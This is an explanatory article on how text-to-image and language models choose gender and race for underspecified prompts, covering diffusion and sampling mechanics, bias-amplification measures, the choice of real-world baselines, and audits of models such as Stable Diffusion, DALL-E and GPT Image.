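# Whether generative models should depict the world as it is or as it ought to be

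## The choice a model makes when the prompt does not say

A text-to-image model turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a photo of a judge", it will normally show a person who looks like a man or a woman, has lighter or darker skin, and seems to be a particular age, although the prompt specifies none of these things. A user who sends the same prompt 100 times gets 100 different pictures and can count how many of the judges appear to be women. Suppose that 30 do. Whether 30 is too few, too many or about right depends on what one compares it with, and on whether pictures of judges should match the judges who exist or a more equal judiciary.

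The same problem arises in text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a sentence or two about "the judge" without indicating the judge's gender, but a longer story will need a name or a pronoun. Researchers usually call the result a choice or a decision, which is shorthand for the outcome of a calculation. Nobody at the company picked a man for the seventeenth picture, and the program has no opinion about who should be a judge.

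### What the prompt leaves out

Linguists call a text underspecified when it leaves out something a reader might need to know. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, applied the idea to image generators. A prompt is underspecified in this sense when it omits a trait that the image must show. Every prompt of reasonable length omits some, such as the position of the light source, the texture of the carpet or the breed of the dog, and most users will not care. Gender is different because it is so easy to omit in English. "A boss addressing workers", one of the paper's examples, is a complete and natural description, but a photograph of the scene has to give the boss a body and a face.

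Hutchinson and colleagues considered two ways to handle an ambiguous prompt. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", keeps the picture as vague as the words. A generator could draw a stick figure, blur the face, or turn the boss away from the camera. The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", returns a set of pictures that covers the range of people the words might describe. They thought the second approach more workable in general, since many ambiguities of language have no visual equivalent.

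Image models seldom depict people of ambiguous gender unless prompted to. *A Friendly Face* (2023), an early study of three image generators, found only a few images in which human annotators could not assign a gender to the person shown. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six later models on hospital professions, and manual sorting of the images found no androgynous figures. Such studies record perceived gender, which is the gender that a viewer or a classifier assigns to a depicted person, who has no gender of their own.

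*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) proposes a harsher name for this, "attribute hallucination", and applies it to any attribute in the image that the prompt did not imply. Taken literally, this definition would make every photo of a doctor a hallucination, since every such photo has attributes the prompt did not request. The paper's own examples point to a narrower complaint, about a pattern across many pictures rather than any single one. "A doctor" may *consistently* produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may *always* come out white and tiered.

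### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a captioned image, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network estimate the noise. In the notation of Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, the noisy version at step *t* is

z_t = α_t · z_0 + σ_t · ε

where z_0 is the original image in compressed form, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t fix how much of each the mixture contains. The network receives z_t, the step number and the caption, and returns an estimate of ε. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean image: (z_t − σ_t · estimated ε) / α_t.

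To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, 28 times in the set-up that Yamamoto and colleagues studied. Each pass removes a little of what the network identifies as noise. Since there was never a picture under the noise, this process invents an image that would be plausible for the caption, given the training data.

Some details of a generated picture settle earlier than others. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image generator's internal activity partway through, at steps 6, 13 and 21. Its accuracy hardly changed from step to step on details the prompt specified, but tended to rise on those the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was "capital letter a". Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing,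 hair, colour and texture became much clearer later. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the detail was still open, because the language model may have missed it.

The evidence for gender is more direct. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", had a classifier label each result as male or female, and looked for where in the network the two groups could be told apart. They compared cross-attention layers, which bring the caption into the image, with self-attention layers, which let one region of the image influence another. The groups were easier to distinguish after self-attention, and adjusting the network's activity there also changed the gender split much more. On a measure where zero means a perfect match with the reference distribution,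 the unmodified model scored 0.564, compared with 0.365 when adjusted after cross-attention and 0.085 when adjusted after self-attention.

Zaleska and colleagues infer that, because "person" does not specify a gender, the figure's gender must come from the starting noise. Self-attention would then combine scattered chance features, such as a hint of long hair in one place and of lipstick in another, into one coherent figure.

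This explains why one run gives a man and the next a woman, but not why 70 runs in 100 give a man rather than 50. That proportion depends on the caption and on what the network learned in training, which together determine how many of the possible starting points lead to each result. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that the text encoder, which converts the caption into numbers, may already link "doctor" mainly with men. A word like "judge" could tilt the odds in the same way before denoising begins.

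Even bland wording can change whom a model depicts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested four near-synonyms as prompts for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 27.5%. Neither phrase mentions gender, and with 400 images for each, the gap is too large to come from chance in the individual runs.

### From probabilities to a word

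A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a score to every token that could come next, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token *i*, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure with the longer text.

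Suppose, as an invented example, that after the words "The judge put down" a model gives "his" a probability of 0.7 and "her" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, ignoring all other continuations. Over many runs, the stories will split 70 to 30. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so the split becomes about 84 to 16. If the program always takes the most likely token, every judge is a man. This last result is a modal output, meaning that the most common type appears nearly every time, with none of the variation found in the population. The model's learned scores are identical in all three cases. A single draw also affects the rest of the story, because once "his" is in the text, "he" becomes far more likely in every later sentence about the same judge.

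The two kinds of program have become less distinct. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator built into ChatGPT that year as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt before making the final image. Such a system may specify the judge's gender in words before it starts drawing.

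### Counting over many runs

A model's output varies by chance, so only repeated runs show what it tends to do. *Beyond the Prompt* used 100 images for each configuration it tested, and Balestrio used 400 for each prompt and model. If 30 of 100 generated judges look like women, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. If 120 of 400 do, the range narrows to between 25.5% and 34.5%. A hundred runs are therefore enough to distinguish this model from one that shows men and women equally often, but not from one that shows women 35% of the time.

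The resulting distribution depends on the model as much as on the prompt. For "a person, photorealistic", Balestrio found that men made up 63.7% of the people generated by GPT Image 1.5 and 1% of those generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The figures come from an automatic classifier that uses only two gender categories, but no plausible error rate would eliminate the gap.

An average over many prompts can hide a lack of variety within each one. If a model always drew judges as men and nurses as women, equal numbers of each would average out to a 50–50 gender split. OpenAI reported both the average and the variety for its 2025 generator. Across underspecified prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the people were male, and only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender in 20 attempts. The company added that its data did not imply a single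 "correct" balance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a later model, reports tests for violent, sexual and other prohibited content but gives no comparable figures on demographics.

A count can show whether a model is biased only when it is compared with a baseline. The baseline may be the base rate, a group's actual share of a population, such as the share of women among a country's judges. It may also be the make-up of the training images, or an equal split. The choice of baseline determines whether a model shows amplification, meaning that its output is skewed in the same direction as the baseline, but more strongly.

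The question of which baseline a system *ought* to match predates today's image generators. In *Design AI so that it's fair*, a 2018 commentary in *Nature*, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger asked whether data should represent the world as it is or "a world that many would aspire to", and who should decide. They had in mind classifiers, hiring tools and translation programs. Google Translate, for example, often turned Spanish phrases about women into "he said". Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by two to one in English text, and each new "he said" on the web added to the imbalance from which later programs would learn. Zou and Schiebinger left their question open. Hutchinson and colleagues raised it again in October 2022, when they asked what range of people a set of pictures of "a boss" should include. It drew wide public attention in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of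 ethnically varied German soldiers of the Second World War.

### Ten CEOs

*Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) sets out the possible answers using a request for ten pictures of CEOs. About 10% of the CEOs of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, are women.

| Target | Rule | Women among ten CEOs |
|---|---|---|
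| Proportional | Outputs match the base rate | 1 |
| Parity | Groups appear equally often, whatever the base rate | 5 |
| Over-representation | A group with a small real share appears more often than the majority | 10 |

Six or more would satisfy the over-representation rule, and ten is the extreme case. Defenders of over-representation usually propose it as a temporary measure, modeled on affirmative action. Smith and colleagues call the parity target "demographic parity" and the proportional target "proportional representation". They also observe that studies often declare a target without saying how close a model must come to it to pass.

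All three rules concern distributions, and no single picture can satisfy or violate the first two. Even ten pictures are weak evidence of whether a generator follows them. Suppose a generator met the proportional target exactly, showing a woman with a probability of 10% on each request. Ten requests in a row would still have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of producing ten men. A user who saw that result might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect a stereotype. The suspicion would be justified if 1,000 requests produced only 20 women.

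People often confuse the question of whether developers should remove a model's exaggeration of real differences with the question of whether outputs should show a more equal world than the one that exists. Raising the 20 women to 100 removes an exaggeration, while raising the 100 to 500 or more deliberately departs from the real proportions and needs a different justification. The objection that correction distorts reality applies only to the increase beyond 100. Up to that point, concern for accuracy is a reason to correct the model, so someone who rejects the parity target can consistently demand that correction.

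People can agree that a model should not exaggerate and still disagree about what counts as exaggeration. The figure of 100 depends on taking "a CEO" to mean the head of a very large American company. The heads of all companies, or of companies in another country, are different populations with their own base rates, and the prompt does not specify which population the user had in mind.

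## What counts as amplification, and compared with what

Suppose that men hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation, appear in 85% of the photographs of it in a model's training data, and make up 95% of the people the model draws when a user names only the occupation. The model has amplified the skew by 10 percentage points compared with its training data and by 15 compared with the world. The 5-point difference arose before training, because the photographs people put online showed proportionally more men than the occupation employs.

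Both figures are correct. The 10 points measure how far the model shifted from its data, and the 15 points measure how far its pictures depart from the workforce, whatever the cause. Measured against an equal split, the third common baseline, the output is 45 points off. But pictures that matched the workforce exactly would still be 30 points off, so the 45 points include the workforce's own imbalance as well as the model's departure from it.

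Researchers sometimes mix these comparisons. Smith and colleagues define amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, yet one of their examples is an audit by Federico Bianchi and colleagues that compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, with real-world statistics. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), by contrast, cite the same audit to argue that a comparison with the workforce cannot show whether the model exaggerated its training data or reproduced it. If the model reproduced its training data, developers need different data to fix the problem, but if it exaggerated that data, they need to change how the model is trained or how it generates images.

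### Four patterns that can look alike

If the model in the example had drawn men 85% of the time, it would have reproduced the skew in its data. Drawing them 95% of the time looks like amplification, but a model with a male default, which tilts towards men whatever the occupation, could give the same result. Testing an occupation with a male majority can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing nursing can, because amplification would increase the share of women and a male default would reduce it.

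Output is modal when it lacks variety, whichever group it shows. If 80% of a country's chefs are men, a model that draws every chef as a man is modal and also amplifies the skew, from 80% to 100%. A model that draws every chef as a woman is equally modal, but it reverses the skew.

The usual measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of each group, and the result is in bits. An even split between two genders has an entropy of 1 bit. At 80/20 the entropy is 0.72 bits, at 95/5 it is 0.29, and at 100/0 it is 0. In the example, the male share is 15 points higher in the pictures than in the workforce, and entropy is 60% lower. Entropy does not show which group is larger. An occupation that is 80% female also scores 0.72, so the measure is useful only alongside the shares.

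### The original measure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the formula from which most later ones descend. They studied programs that label photographs rather than create them, including one that names the activity in a picture and the gender of the person doing it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c counts how often the two occur together and the sum runs over all genders. If a gender already has more than half of an activity in the training set, and its score is higher still in the program's predictions, the program has amplified the bias. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the predictions, an amplification of 18 points. Across 212 verbs the average was 5 points. It rose to 7.2 for verbs that already leaned at least 70% one way. "Tuning", as of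 an instrument or an engine, went from 88% men to 100%.

In the simplest case, according to Zhao and colleagues, a program exaggerates the data it learns from because a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to give the majority label every time. Suppose that 66% of pictures of people cooking show women, and that the pictures contain no usable clue to gender. Always answering "woman" is right 66% of the time, while answering "woman" at random in 66% of cases is right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²).

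Training an image generator does not create the same incentive, because it rewards matching the whole range of pictures that go with a caption, and the best match would reproduce the proportions in the training data. If generators do amplify, the amplification must have another cause.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 formula does not always separate amplification from a male default. They re-examined the predictions of Zhao and colleagues for a collection of photographs in which men outnumbered women by about 2.5 to 1. The formula classed ovens as a male-leaning object because men appeared in more than half (56%) of the pictures with ovens, although men were rarer beside ovens than in the collection as a whole. The program then strengthened a stereotype by pairing ovens with women more often than the data did, but the formula returned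 −0.10, a reduction. Their replacement compares each pairing with the group's overall share, so an object leans male only if men appear with it more often than their numbers would predict.

They also noticed that the program found men in 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. After they moved the program's cut-off so that the two figures matched, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 0.021. So nearly all of the apparent exaggeration of links between gender and particular objects came from a general tilt towards men.

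The replacement also separates two directions of error. A labelling program may wrongly label a keyboard as present because the image shows a man, or wrongly label a person as a man because the image shows a keyboard. With a prompt such as "a photo of a judge", only the second kind can occur, since the user supplies the occupation and the model supplies the gender. Other researchers have extended the measures to computer-generated captions. According to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), one such measure can give inconsistent scores depending on which program converts the sentences into numbers.

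### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

A general tilt and an exaggeration of differences become distinguishable when an audit covers many occupations, some mostly male and some mostly female. The auditor plots the share of women in the output against the base rate for each occupation and fits a line:

output share = m + α + β · (base rate − m)

Here m is the base rate of the median occupation. The intercept α is the output's departure from reality at that point, which is the same everywhere if the model's shift is uniform. The slope β measures how the model changes the differences between occupations. At 1 the model preserves them, above 1 it exaggerates them, and below 1 it flattens them. The invented figures below use a median of 40% women, an intercept of −10 points and a slope of 1.25.

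| Women in the workforce | Women in output, shift only | Women in output, exaggeration only | Women in output, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

In the last column, the occupation that is 80% female is also 80% female in the model's output, because the tilt towards men cancels the exaggeration of the female majority. An audit of that occupation alone would miss both faults. In the occupation that is 80% male, the two faults combine to reduce the share of women from 20% to 5%.

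van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, applied this approach to workers invented by four language models. They fitted a logistic curve, which cannot go below 0% or above 100% as a straight line eventually would. They centred it on the median occupation because an intercept at zero would describe a job with no women in it, far from most of the data. They also reported entropy and the share of the most common group. If a model's output is fully modal, every occupation sits at 0% or 100%, and the fitted curve mainly records where the model switches from men to women.

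Some studies use "amplification" for any gap between a model's output and the workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, subtract the real share of women in an occupation from the share in the pictures and call the result an "amplification gap". The name fits when an occupation is mostly male and the pictures show even fewer women. But one of their largest gaps is for social workers, who are 82% women in the American workforce and only 22% women in the pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion. That model reversed the skew, so its error is better described as a male default.

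### The puzzle in Stable Diffusion

It is hard to establish whether an image generator amplifies the biases in its training data, because few companies publish that data. Stable Diffusion was an exception, since it was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the model's images directly with that training data.

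They chose 62 occupations, from mechanic to dietitian, and inserted each into four prompts: "a photo of the face of", "a portrait photo of", and a photo of the person "smiling" or "at work". For every occupation and prompt they generated 500 pictures. For the training side they sampled 500 pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. An automatic classifier assigned perceived gender to both sets, and they kept only pictures with a single face on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, the published version, the measure reads

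A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For the occupation at the start of this section, G is 5 and T is 15, so A is 45 − 35 = 10 points.

Because A is calculated from absolute values, it doesn't show when an occupation's majority gender changes. If an occupation went from 82% women in the photographs to 22% in the output, A would be −4, which looks like a slight improvement. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations whose majority gender changed. Five changed under every prompt: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. The averages below measure only exaggeration among the remaining occupations, not every way the model departed from its data. They are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and version 1.5 gave similar results.

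| What Seshadri and colleagues compared | Average apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Standard prompts with captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Standard prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Standard prompts with similarly worded captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts, with the same captions' pictures | 0.68 |

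The second row depends on caption writers' tendency to mention what a reader would not assume. In the training pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender of 68% of the women (as in "a female mechanic") and 30% of the men. Across occupations, the more women the photographs showed, the less often captions said that someone was a woman (a correlation of −0.46).

The effect on a model can be large. Imagine 100 photographs of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women, with captions that follow those rates. About 56 of the men and 6 of the women have captions that do not mention gender, so women are 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions omit gender. The prompt "a mechanic" also omits gender. If the model responds with 10% women, it has exaggerated the imbalance in the full collection but matched the proportion among photographs with captions like the prompt.

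Seshadri and colleagues' opening illustration has the same structure. Women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures overall, 40% where the caption states gender, and 10% where it does not. They are also 10% of the engineers in the output. Smith and colleagues quote the drop from 25% to 10% as their main example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues go on to explain most such drops in another way.

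Other differences in wording mattered. Captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or organisation, while the prompt produced heads of state, frequently American ones. Captions also described clothes, places and activities that hint at gender without naming it. The researchers removed some of these mismatches by selecting captions worded like the prompts.

More than half of the captions behind the 0.68 in the last row state a gender, and for those the model generates the stated gender 98.4% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. Among captions that do not state a gender, the figure was 2.05 points, which is still small but is a better estimate of what remains when prompt and caption match. The 4.35 in the row above averages very different results. It was 1.11 for "a photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and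 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Matching the captions explained most of the apparent amplification for the first prompt but only about half of it for the second.

A user who asks for "a mechanic" still gets about half as many women as the photographs of mechanics contain, and never sees the captions. But much of the gap comes from a mismatch between how people caption photographs and how they write prompts, so adding more photographs of female mechanics would help less if every new caption said "female". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts.

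### What the data leave unexplained

Some exaggeration can come from settings that operators choose after training. Most diffusion models use a technique called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then pushes the picture further in the direction of the difference:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

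The larger w is, the more the picture resembles a typical example of what the user asked for. Roos and colleagues trained small models on data with known skews, such as a set of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The same trained network produced output that was less skewed than the data under weak guidance and more skewed under strong guidance. Changing only the number of denoising steps also shifted the share of men in Stable Diffusion's output for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", which ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Anyone claiming that a model amplifies a skew therefore needs to state the settings as well as the baseline.

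*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison that is easy to misread. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in one LAION collection. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, they then compared the share of women in the photographs with the share in Stable Diffusion's pictures. A straight line fitted to these shares accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories. They found similar results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and concluded that the LAION data predict 60–70% of gender bias.

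That percentage measures how closely the categories follow a line, regardless of the line's slope, so it does not separate the data's contribution to the bias from the model's. If a model exaggerated every skew by the same factor, the categories would fall exactly on a line and the data would "predict" 100% of the model's bias. The result does show that the ranking of categories in the output, from most male to most female, comes largely from the photographs.

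### Choosing a figure for the real world

Wang and Russakovsky show how much a verdict can depend on the baseline. They had FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, choose pronouns for a list of occupations, then scored the same outputs against four baselines. Amplification was +0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", +0.091 with "they" as a third equal option, and +0.037 against the pairings in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data. It was −0.125 against American labour statistics for 2016, which means the model weakened the real skews on average. The model still favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the skew of male occupations and weakened that of female ones, but these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

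Someone who settles on workforce statistics still has to choose a country. Women are a minority of doctors in some countries and a majority in others, and a prompt in English could come from almost anywhere. Many audits use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which are detailed and free. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets users select American or global proportions or enter their own. The experiments use global figures where these exist, and the system uses an equal split when a user wants no outside statistics. Letting users choose makes the choice visible, but a user who doesn't choose still gets the designers' default.

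The year of the comparison data also matters. Gupta and Brown, and van der Linden and colleagues, both use averages for 2023, but models are trained on photographs and texts accumulated over many years. If women have been entering an occupation quickly, a model that matches its 2010 workforce could appear to amplify the skew of 2023.

The choice of job category can matter most. Gupta and Brown needed a base rate for "cleaner", which covers two American job categories. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%, with a warning. The average is a reasonable overall figure for a large set of pictures, but it describes neither job. A set that matched reality in detail would show mostly men in office corridors and mostly women in hotel rooms, and a model could reach 46% overall while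 getting both proportions wrong.

"Scientist" has the same problem. The official category is 48% women, but Gupta and Brown put physicists at about 20% and psychologists at about 75%. Their figure for chief executives is 31%, three times the share among Fortune 500 chief executives.

Some prompts make the reference population clear. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which calls the choice of reference population a main challenge for its method, gives the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. That was a men's tournament, so a model that shows only men has made no error. The choice is harder for the much larger number of prompts that name a role but no time, place or event.

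### Inmates, terrorists and attractive people

For some prompts, it is unclear whether any statistic could serve as the reference. For *INFELM*, a test developed at TikTok, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked nine image generators for subjects including "a thief", "a convict", "a Harvard student" and "an attractive person". They note that official statistics could be used as the reference, but they assume equal shares for every group. To calculate a bias score, they add up the differences between each group's share of the images and its expected share, then divide by the largest possible total. A model fails if it scores 0.2 or more. If an occupation is 80% male and a model shows men in exactly 80% of its images, the model scores 0.6 and fails.

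Under this rule, a model that tends to draw convicts as men is unfair. Yet official records show that men are the large majority of prisoners everywhere. An equal split is a parity target here, so a model that misses it has not necessarily exaggerated anything.

Race and skin tone are harder, even for "an inmate". Prison records show whom a state has imprisoned, not who commits crimes, because policing, prosecution and sentencing come in between. Wang and Russakovsky similarly argue that a program that predicts reoffending could perpetuate past bias even if it showed no amplification, because it learns from arrest records. Prison figures might therefore suit "an inmate" but mislead for "a criminal", which also covers people who have not been caught.

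There is no agreed population to compare a model's images of "a terrorist" with. Any count depends on who compiled the list, which countries and decades it covers, and whom the compilers called a terrorist. The training data offer a poor baseline. Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the people in the whole collection. The share of people whom a classifier labelled as Middle Eastern was 206% higher in the crime-related images, or about three times its usual level. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of white people 22% lower. The classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. A generator that copied these proportions would show no amplification against its data, but the proportions reflect what people photographed, captioned and posted,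 and are not evidence about who commits crimes.

There is no real-world count of attractive people to compare a model's pictures with. A survey could establish whom a particular group of raters finds attractive, but the result would describe the raters. An equal split is no more factual. The model's pictures of "an attractive person" can still be compared with its pictures of "a person", following the logic that Girrbach and colleagues applied to crime words. If skin is lighter in the first set, the model associates lighter skin with attractiveness. The comparison does not show the right proportions for either prompt.

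### What an uncertain baseline can still show

Gupta and Brown reply to doubts about their figures by arguing that the direction of the error stays the same whichever baseline one chooses. This mostly holds for cleaners. The four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested showed between 8% and 20% women, below even the 29% of janitors who are women. But the size of the error depends on the baseline, and for the version that showed 8%, it could be 21 or 81 percentage points.

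The argument works when the output lies outside the whole range of plausible base rates, after allowing for chance. Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each occupation and version, so an observed 20% is compatible with a long-run share of up to about 29%, and the least skewed result for cleaners only just falls outside the range. For scientists, the outputs ranged from 1% to 18% women. All are far below the official figure of 48%, but 18% is indistinguishable from the figure for physicists. Anyone can defend a model against the charge of amplification by picking a narrow enough subfield, so the argument requires deciding beforehand which populations a word could reasonably mean.

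When a generator's output falls within the range of real-world figures, it is unclear whether it exaggerates or understates a disparity. If 20% of the chief executives it drew were women, that would be too many compared with the Fortune 500, where about 10% are women, and too few compared with chief executives in general, where 31% are. One person could call that output a stereotype and another an overcorrection, and each could cite a correct statistic. For "an attractive person", there is no range of real-world figures to compare the output with.

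Where the argument holds, it also sets a minimum for how far to correct, which for cleaners is 29% women. Whether to go further, to 46% or 89%, depends on which cleaners the user meant.

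## What audits of image generators have found

To audit an image generator, researchers send it a fixed list of prompts, collect pictures for each one, label the people shown, and compare the totals with a baseline. The audits published since 2023 use different models, prompts and labelling methods, so their percentages can rarely be compared directly. When two audits of the same model disagree, differences in labelling may be the cause.

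### The first audits

One of the earliest audits examined Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) summarised it for policymakers in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of the face of", followed by an occupation or other description, and generated 100 pictures for each prompt. The software developers in the pictures were more often white and male than American software developers are. "A person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features. In the same year, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues published *Stable Bias*, which covered about 150 occupations. Gupta and Brown describe its main finding as pervasive male and white dominance.

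Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared images from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion with 2022 US labour statistics. They kept 50 pictures per occupation, had three crowd workers label each one, and took the majority answer. DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the real share of women in 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in 7.

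Even a generator that matched the workforce exactly would not have scored 43, because 50 pictures give a noisy estimate. When half of an occupation's workers are women, the generator's batch of 50 pictures would land within five points of that share only about 52% of the time. The odds are generally better for less balanced occupations. The generator would therefore pass in at least 22 or so of the 43 occupations, which makes a score of 8 much too low for chance to explain.

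DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both underrepresented women among technical writers and bartenders compared with their real share, but Stable Diffusion overrepresented them among pilots and police officers. The models ranked occupations by share of women more accurately than they reproduced the percentages. Across occupations, the share of women in the pictures correlated with the real share at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion.

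The racial makeup of the pictures was further from reality. In 72% of the occupations, DALL-E 2 drew no Black people. If 12% of an occupation's workers are Black, an accurate generator would produce a set of 50 pictures with no Black people about once in 600 attempts.

Bloomberg's 2023 investigation of Stable Diffusion covered 14 jobs and three prompts related to crime. According to @Leonardonclt (2023), one of the two reporters, 34% of American judges are women, but only 3% of the generated judges looked like women. The model also gave fast-food workers darker skin 70% of the time, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. The second comparison is less exact than the first, because skin tone in a picture does not correspond neatly to a racial category in a workforce survey.

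### Thirteen models and one set of prompts

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave the same 75 prompts to 13 commercial models. A third of the prompts described jobs stereotypically associated with men, a third jobs associated with women, and a third jobs with no strong association. Each model generated one picture per prompt, except for ten refusals, which left 965 pictures.

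| | Men in male-typed jobs (%) | Men in neutral jobs (%) | Men in female-typed jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 81.1 | 49.8 | 17.0 |
| All 13 models | 93.0 | 68.3 | 22.5 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 44 | 16 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 37.5 |

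Taken together, the models exaggerated the male majority in male-typed jobs by about 12 points. In female-typed jobs they slightly understated the female majority, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The paper's text describes this difference as a shortage of men, apparently because of confusion over a minus sign, but its averages show a surplus.

A male default combined with a general exaggeration of differences would produce this one-sided result, since the two roughly cancel in jobs held mostly by women. A rough calculation from the averages in the table supports that explanation. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when the share *p* is 50% and grow without limit as *p* approaches 100%. A line through the figures for male-typed and female-typed jobs gives

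log-odds of a man in the pictures = 0.76 + 1.26 × log-odds of a man in the workforce

The 0.76 measures the tilt towards men, and the slope of 1.26 measures the exaggeration. The line predicts 68% men for the neutral jobs, which were not used to fit it, and the actual figure is 68.3%. Three averages over 13 dissimilar products are not enough to prove that this description is right, but it fits them closely.

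Models differ in how much they default to men and how much they exaggerate the differences between jobs. Gen-4 had no overall male default, since men made up 46.7% of the people it drew, but it exaggerated heavily, drawing men in 24 of 25 male-typed jobs and only 1 of 25 female-typed ones. Recraft V3 drew men in 24 of the 25 neutral jobs. Nova Canvas flattened the differences between jobs. The percentage for each job group rests on about 25 pictures, so Gen-4's 40% men for neutral jobs is compatible with a long-run share from 23% to 59%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish Gen-4 from Recraft V3 but not from Imagen 4.

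Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells such tests. Its software wrote the prompts and used a language model to judge whether each picture showed a man. One person checked 140 of these judgements and agreed with 135. The labour figures are indirect, since Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median answer for each job. He has kept the full set of prompts private so that developers cannot tune their models to it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

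He concludes that strong bias results from design choices, because some models show so little of it. The variation proves that a commercial generator can avoid a strong skew, but it isn't clear from these results what Amazon did differently. The difference could lie in the training data, the training method or a hidden step that rewrites prompts.

### The same job from different models

Image generators from the same company can differ widely in how often they draw men. FLUX1.1 pro, a commercial model from Black Forest Labs, drew men in every male-typed job in Contreras's test. *Beyond the Prompt* tested FLUX.1-dev, a model from the same company that anyone can download, and found that only 23% of its surgeons and 9% of its paramedics were men. Most surgeons are men in reality, so FLUX.1-dev reversed the skew that most other models exaggerate.

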